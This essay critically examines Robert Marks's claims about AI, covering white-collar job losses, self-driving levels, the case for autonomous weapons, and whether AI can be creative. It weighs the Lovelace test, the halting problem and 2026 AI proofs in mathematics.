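Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) reports on an analysis by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The analysis found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations attribute the gap to hires that employers never made, and name AI as a possible cause.

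This is a bigger problem for Marks's argument, because many of the workers he considers safe are white-collar. But the 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued. The decline also began a month after the release of GPT-4, before most employers could have reorganized around it. Interest rates were high at the time and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring, and the figures can't separate these causes from AI.

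A better approach is to compare workers at the same employer who differ in their exposure to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen did this with payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). After allowing for changes that affected a whole firm, they found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. Employment among more experienced workers in those occupations held steady. This suggests that AI reduces entry-level hiring. If so, Marks's advice is safer for an established programmer than for a student.

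### Cars that drive anywhere

Engineers sort automated driving into levels. A level 4 car drives itself without needing a person to take over, but only under set conditions, such as within one city or in good weather. A level 5 car could go anywhere a human driver could.

Marks has doubted level 5 for years, and he was right to separate it from level 4. In January 2021, Mind Matters' *#8 AI 2020 Smash Hit* listed practical self-driving cars among the real advances of 2020 that he and two colleagues had picked. Its subtitle said that level 4 was "working well" while those pursuing level 5 were "nowhere". In their 2022 paper, Haug and colleagues call unintended contingencies "a major obstacle" to level 5 and add that some developers have given up. For the second point, they cite an article about Starsky Robotics, a truck company that closed in 2020. Starsky is a poor example because it was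 never aiming for level 5. It planned to have people steer its trucks remotely once they left the highway.

The record since then fits the distinction. By early 2026 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. These are level 4 services, and nobody sells a level 5 car. Waymo chooses the area, maps it in detail beforehand and has remote staff who can give a car guidance when it meets a situation it can't handle.

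But level 4 automation has gone further than Marks's arguments suggest. In a 2018 passage quoted by Mind Matters News, Dembski wrote that fully automated vehicles face too many unpredictable dangers without a "virtual railroad", a phrase he credits to Marks. He meant roads with uniform lanes, predictable access and electronic sensors. Waymo's cars use ordinary streets. Its maps provide some of a railroad's predictability, but they can't show where a cyclist will swerve or a bag will blow across the road. A Waymo car in San Francisco still meets far more contingencies than anyone could list, and it usually handles them.

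In *The Case for Killer Robots*, Marks (2020) proposes a sensible standard for self-driving cars. He argues that they will always kill some people because nobody can anticipate every contingency, but that society might adopt them once they kill significantly fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million driverless miles, the company's cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. That is very encouraging, but it doesn't quite meet Marks's standard, which is about deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would on average have caused less than one death over that distance, and the study is too small to compare deaths.

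Self-driving cars could also replace drivers without reaching Level 5. Even if Dembski is right to doubt that automated driving will ever work on the back roads of West Virginia, where Marks comes from, taxi drivers in San Francisco could still lose their jobs.

### The case for autonomous weapons

Marks supports weapons that choose their own targets, although he doesn't trust an app to lock his front door, mainly because he thinks going without them would be worse. He argues that advanced weapons win wars and that fear of them prevents wars. China, Russia and Iran are all pursuing AI, and he doesn't believe hostile governments would respect a ban, so he thinks the United States has to develop lethal AI and defences against it.

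Marks's example of useful fear is Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. He had a related Navy research grant in 1988 and credits the plan with helping to bring down the Soviet Union. Historians disagree about how much it mattered, and the United States never built the system. If Marks is right about its effect, the plan worked because the Soviets overestimated the technology, which makes it an awkward example for a critic of hype.

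Marks wants people to supervise autonomous weapons whenever possible, but he lists cases where they can't. Drones in a battle between two swarms may have to react within milliseconds. The crew of a ship under attack from many supersonic missiles has no time to consider each one. An enemy can jam radio signals, which also barely travel through water or cave walls, so a submarine drone, for example, may have to act alone.

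Marks admits that weapons are harder to test than cars. He calls a problem "AI ergodic" if past experience helps to predict new cases. Highway driving qualifies, since roads change little and hardly anyone is trying to make the cars crash. In war, the enemy deliberately creates situations unlike the training data, for instance by using decoys. Engineers also have few wars in which to test their designs.

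His solution is to keep each weapon's mission narrow. The example in the 2022 paper is the Harpy, an Israeli missile that circles over a chosen area until it detects a radar signal, then follows the signal to its source and destroys the radar. Haug and colleagues say that missiles of this kind have "historically worked without flaw", though they give no figures. The example fits Marks's wider view because a Harpy has one task and responds to one kind of signal, while a level 5 car has to deal with whatever is on the road.

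A weapon with a narrow task is more predictable, but it can still kill the wrong people. A Harpy can find a radar without detecting whether there is a school next to it. Marks's own example of a simple, well-understood autonomous weapon is the land mine, which needs little testing because it explodes when something presses on it, whether that is a soldier or a child.

This is close to the main objection to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2016) called for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks". UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in 2018 that machines with the power and discretion to take lives are "morally repugnant". On this view, a person should decide on each attack, however accurate the machine is.

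Marks replies that AI has no more ethics than a toaster, so responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. He adds that precise weapons can spare civilians, and contrasts them with the bombing of Dresden, which killed more than 20,000 people. When Rob Atkinson and a colleague interviewed Marks for the technology policy think tank ITIF (2020), Atkinson went further, arguing that robots can be more ethical than soldiers because robots follow their code, while soldiers get tired and sometimes murder innocent people.

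The point about precision is good and could outweigh the objection if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians. The point about responsibility is much weaker, because it conflicts with Marks's own view that even the best programmers can't foresee every contingency. If a weapon does something terrible and nobody was careless or stupid, he calls it an accident. So in the unforeseen cases Marks expects, nobody would be to blame for the deaths, and nobody would have decided to kill those people either.

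Marks also says that lethal AI "cannot be banned", but his own evidence is mixed. He notes that the major powers haven't used chemical or biological weapons against each other on the battlefield since the First World War. Land mines are a closer comparison. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the Baltic states moved to leave because they feared Russia. Marks would have predicted that, but members had by then destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, so a ban can remove many weapons even if some of the most powerful countries refuse to join.

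## The claim that AI will never be creative

When Marks says that machines won't replace novelists or physicians, he relies on a claim about every computer anyone could ever build. He argues for it most fully in Salvo's *Cannot Compute*, a magazine article from 2023. The core of the argument is short:

1. Computers can only run algorithms.
2. Creativity is not algorithmic.
3. So no computer will ever be creative.

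Marks bases the word "ever" on what he calls the Church-Turing thesis. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. It can compute anything a modern computer can, though it might take a billion times longer. Marks infers that whatever is non-computable today will also be non-computable on future machines. This is true of any kind of computer that engineers know how to build, so if the first two steps of his argument are true, the third follows.

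Marks therefore means "never" as a claim of impossibility, not a forecast. In his 2026 lecture summary, he compares the limits of computers to the impossibility of perpetual motion and of trisecting an angle with only a compass and straightedge. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no compass-and-straightedge method can trisect every angle. These tools can only construct lengths that come from whole numbers by arithmetic and square roots. Trisecting a 60° angle requires the cosine of 20°, which solves the equation 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0, and no combination of arithmetic and square roots gives a solution, however good the compass is. If creativity were impossible for computers in the same way, impressive AI would not be evidence against Marks.

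But Wantzel had exact definitions of both the task and the tools, while Marks has one only for the tools. In the Salvo article he asks how anyone could back up his "bold claim" that creativity is non-computable, and answers that "a creativity test is needed". A test can't show that creativity is non-computable, because even if every program so far had failed it, the next one might pass. The argument depends on step 2, and Marks has no proof of it.

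### From the halting problem to human minds

Marks does cite real theorems about what algorithms can't do. The best known concerns the halting problem, and it shows that no single program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a contrary program that takes a program's code, uses the checker to predict whether that program would halt when given its own code, and then does the opposite. When given its own code, the contrary program halts only if the checker predicts that it won't, so the checker is wrong in at least one case. Rice's theorem extends this result to most questions about what programs do, such as whether one will ever print the number 3.

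None of this shows that people can do better. A program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Working out whether it halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture. Mathematicians had been trying to do that since 1742, and Marks still listed the conjecture among the great unsolved problems in 2025. Both people and programs can solve many other cases of the halting problem.

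The theorems also concern methods that have to work in infinitely many cases, and they don't show that any particular piece of work is impossible for a computer to produce. A novel is a finite string of letters, so some program prints it. A computer could even find any formal proof that exists by listing every string of symbols in order of length and checking each one. That search would take absurdly long, but Turing's theorem doesn't rule out a quicker one.

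Marks needs a further argument to exempt people from the limits on algorithms, and he takes it from the physicist Roger Penrose. Penrose starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. He argues that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so their understanding can't come from such rules. The usual objection is that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and people often can't tell whether complicated rules are consistent. A computer can also prove that if the rules are consistent, the statement is true, and people may not be able to do more than that.

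In *Will AI Succeed?*, his half of a planned debate book, the computer scientist William Rapaport says that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that thinking is non-computable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance, unlike the proof about the halting problem. This leaves step 2 as a conjecture, though it doesn't show that thinking is computable.

### The Lovelace test

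Rapaport's opponent in that book is Selmer Bringsjord, who helped devise Marks's preferred test of creativity. The test takes its name from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, wanted to replace Turing's own test, in which a computer has to pass for a person in conversation, because they thought it rewarded tricks. Under their definition, a program passes if:

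- it produces some output
- the output comes from a process the program can repeat, and not from a hardware fluke
- the designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the program produced it.

Marks's wording is looser than that of the 2001 definition. In *Machines with Minds?*, an excerpt from his 2022 book, he asks whether the programmer can explain the result "looking back", but then says that "anything outside of what code was programmed to do" would pass. In *Is AI Truly Creative?* (Mind Matters, August 2025), he asks for a result "beyond the explanation or intent of its programmer". The 2001 definition doesn't mention intent, and the difference matters because a programmer can intend a program to find good ideas without being able to explain how it found one.

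Marks's best example comes from his own research for the US Navy. He and Ben Thompson of Penn State simulated a room in which "bullies" hunted "dweebs". An evolutionary program searched thousands of possible rules of behaviour for the ones that kept the last dweeb alive longest. They were surprised by the winning strategy, in which one dweeb led all the bullies round in circles while the others huddled in a corner, and after the bullies killed it, another took its place.

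Marks and Thompson, the program's designers, didn't foresee the sacrificial strategy it produced, but they can explain it. They chose the goal and the range of possible rules, they can run the search again, and anyone watching can see why the chase adds seconds to the swarm's life. So the program fails the third condition, and Marks is right that a surprising output isn't enough to show creativity.

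He dismisses AlphaGo in the same way, but less convincingly. In 2016 this Go program made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts didn't understand at first and later admired. Marks replies that its designers had trained it to play Go "and that's what it did". His reply explains why AlphaGo was playing Go, but not why it chose that move. He says that to pass, AlphaGo would have to do something outside its programming, such as beat all comers at Parcheesi.

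### Open problems in mathematics

Marks also set a more objective test in the August 2025 article. He wrote that AI would achieve creativity "in the fullest, most undeniable sense" when it solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics "without human guidance". One of his four examples was the Riemann hypothesis. He said that an AI asked to prove it would only acknowledge that no proof existed.

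Fifteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. It states that all the zeros except some well-understood ones lie on a single line. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Faisal (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* that the Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematical library certified the proof the next day.

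This proof doesn't meet Marks's condition, because Alpöge guided the search. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the work away from an easier setting and into another that offered a chance of combining two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Two results from OpenAI are better candidates. In October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim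 hinges on one sphere*. Lean has checked the local smoothing proof and the main Poincaré result.

These results resemble the human achievements that Marks's article cites as true creativity. One is Hannah Cairo's disproof, at 17, of a 40-year-old conjecture about waves. Another is Grigori Perelman's proof of the original Poincaré conjecture, about three-dimensional spheres. OpenAI's models have now settled a major problem in each mathematician's field.

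Someone at OpenAI presumably had to set the models to work, but that can't count as disqualifying guidance, since Cairo too came to her problem through someone else, in a homework assignment from Ruixiang Zhang at Berkeley. Both results pass Marks's test unless OpenAI's staff supplied key ideas.

### Two meanings of "explain"

The Lovelace test gives a less clear answer. If an explanation has to trace how a model reached its result, engineers can't yet give a complete one. They can record every multiplication inside a network, but they can't use those billions of numbers to fully explain why it produced one idea and not another.

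Understanding the finished proof doesn't solve this problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts can explain why the argument works, but not how the model found it. For the full Riemann hypothesis, they couldn't yet explain even why the proof works. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted five days after the announcement that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation.

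If that is what "explain" means, AI has passed the Lovelace test, but so has a lot of software that nobody would call creative. A network that mistakes a husky for a wolf for unknown reasons would pass as easily as one that proves a theorem. Whether a model passes would also depend on the state of research. If someone learned next year how to trace the origin of a model's proof, that model would no longer count as creative.

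If knowing how engineers trained a model is enough to explain its output, no program can ever pass the Lovelace test, because someone always knows the training method. Marks leans toward this standard. He wrote in 2025 that chatbots do what people intended when they adopted the transformer design, and a piece on GPT-3 listed under *Lovelace test* at Mind Matters uses similar reasoning. He also says that his dweebs would pass the test if they attacked a bully, but that "it will never happen" because the code doesn't allow it. A test that no program could pass provides no evidence that programs lack creativity. The standard would also be awkward to apply to people, since nobody would conclude that Shakespeare hadn't been creative if neuroscientists worked out exactly how brains learn.

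Marks would probably reply that the credit belongs to the programmer "who chose the set of solutions to be explored", as he writes in another excerpt that Mind Matters published from his 2022 book. That is fair for the swarm, since he and Thompson picked a limited range of rules and a precise goal. The argument is much weaker for a language model, which can in principle produce any text, because whoever devised the alphabet also fixed the set of possible plays and deserves no credit for *Hamlet*.

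### Combining ideas and inventing them

Marks's fullest response to AI mathematics came in May 2026, before any of the autumn results. OpenAI had announced that a model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Mind Matters' *What AI Has and Hasn’t Solved Recently in Math* (2026), Marks called the work "jaw-dropping". He was even more astonished that OpenAI hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics. He had asked something similar of AlphaGo, that it succeed at something outside its special training.

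He also disputed OpenAI's claim that this was the first prominent open problem AI had solved autonomously, because he thought AI had already solved others. If he was right, AI had arguably passed his 2025 test before he wrote the article, but he doesn't mention that test.

Marks distinguishes "horizontal" innovation, which combines known ideas, from "vertical" innovation, which requires "raw creativity". Newton's calculus and Claude Shannon's information theory are vertical, while Robert Kearns's intermittent windshield wiper, inspired by the blinking of an eye, is horizontal. The Erdős result is also horizontal, because the model applied tools from a different branch of mathematics. Marks says he will accept that AI is capable of vertical innovation when it has "the equivalent of a true flash of genius", and that he has seen no evidence of one.

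The distinction is reasonable, but it sets a much stricter standard, and some of the human examples he gave in 2025 might not meet it. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by establishing a link between elliptic curves and modular forms, two subjects that others had developed. Perelman built on Richard Hamilton's Ricci flow, a method for gradually evening out the curvature of a space. Both men added a great deal of their own, but Marks doesn't explain how much is enough, and he admits that the boundary can be fuzzy.

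*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) takes a more natural view. It counts choosing the right direction and recognizing an unexpected connection as forms of creativity. If they weren't, Kearns and most other inventors wouldn't be creative either. The essay agrees with Marks that AI had not yet developed a substantial new theory to solve a problem, but predicts that this will change, probably soon. It may have changed already, but mathematicians can't be sure whether the Riemann proof contains a new theory until they have worked through it.

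### Mappouras's alternative

Georgios Mappouras, a computer engineer in Silicon Valley, thinks Marks conceded too much in May. In Mind Matters' *Horizontal Innovation Requires More Than Novel Outputs* (2026), he argues that AI produces new outputs but doesn't invent new algorithms. A chess engine's surprising moves, for example, come from a search method that people designed. He says deep learning systems also search a space that people designed.

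But AI has invented algorithms. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on, by about 1%. That is a small gain, but Marks wrote in the Salvo article that AI could not create more powerful programs at all. Mappouras could object that AlphaEvolve only carried out a search that humans designed, but the same reasoning would deny people credit for inventing backpropagation, because they didn't design their own brains.

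His criticism of the Lovelace test is stronger. On Marks's podcast, summarised in Mind Matters' *The Challenge of Proving Creativity in AI*, he pointed out that a designer who sets out to build a creative machine shouldn't be surprised when it works. Researchers would also have to search all the training data to show that it didn't already contain the output.

Mark Riedl had already tried to repair the test in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014), which dropped the requirement that the designer be unable to explain the output. Instead, a person asks for a certain kind of work, such as a story, sets some constraints and judges the result.

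Mappouras (2025), in *Turing Test 2.0*, looks for a gain in ability. He divides a system's information into functional information (F), which it can use to do things, and non-functional information (N), which it has but can't yet use. A system shows general intelligence if it turns part of N into new functional information (*i*). His example is Turing's wartime work on the German Enigma code. Turing knew how the machine worked (F) and had intercepted messages (N). He realized that recurring phrases, such as those in weather reports, could help break the code (*i*), and could then decode messages much faster.

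An examiner picks a task that the system can't do without *i*, and follows three rules:

1. *i* must be part of N.
2. *i* must not be part of F.
3. The system gets no outside information except whether each attempt passed or failed.

The system passes if it eventually learns to do the task consistently. One such success is enough.

This is a better test because a machine could pass it without baffling its designers. DeepSeek's reasoning model may have come close to passing, since it got much better at olympiad mathematics by learning from little more than whether its answers were right. Mappouras could object that the skill was already in the model's F. That would be hard to check, so his second rule has much the same problem he found in the Lovelace test.

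### Feeling and understanding

Marks also claims that computers will never feel or understand anything, and mathematical results don't settle either question. In the Salvo article he imagines describing the taste of an orange to a man born without taste or smell. No description would give the man the experience, so Marks concludes that no programmer could write it in code and that it must be non-computable. This doesn't follow, because the example shows that describing an experience is different from having it, which would be true even if every process in the brain were computable. The example leaves open which physical systems can have experiences.

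To argue that AI lacks understanding, Marks relies on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room". In Marks's version, a man who can't read Chinese receives a question, finds the same question among billions in his filing cabinets and copies out the stored answer. He seems fluent but doesn't understand the question or the answer. This describes current AI poorly, since AI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture wasn't a stored answer it could look up. Searle's original argument holds up better because his man follows rules for manipulating symbols instead of looking up whole answers. In principle, someone could carry out all of a language model's arithmetic by hand without knowing what it was about.

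A common reply is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does. A new proof by a machine wouldn't show which view is right, because both allow for it. In the everyday sense, a model that can use a field's concepts to settle an old problem understands the field well. Marks means something closer to awareness, and he may be right that computers lack it.

Marks ties consciousness too closely to creativity. In 2022 he wrote of assessing creativity "and therefore consciousness and humanness", which would commit him to calling a machine conscious if it passed a creativity test. If he dropped that link, he could accept that AI had done creative mathematics in 2026 and still deny that it feels anything.
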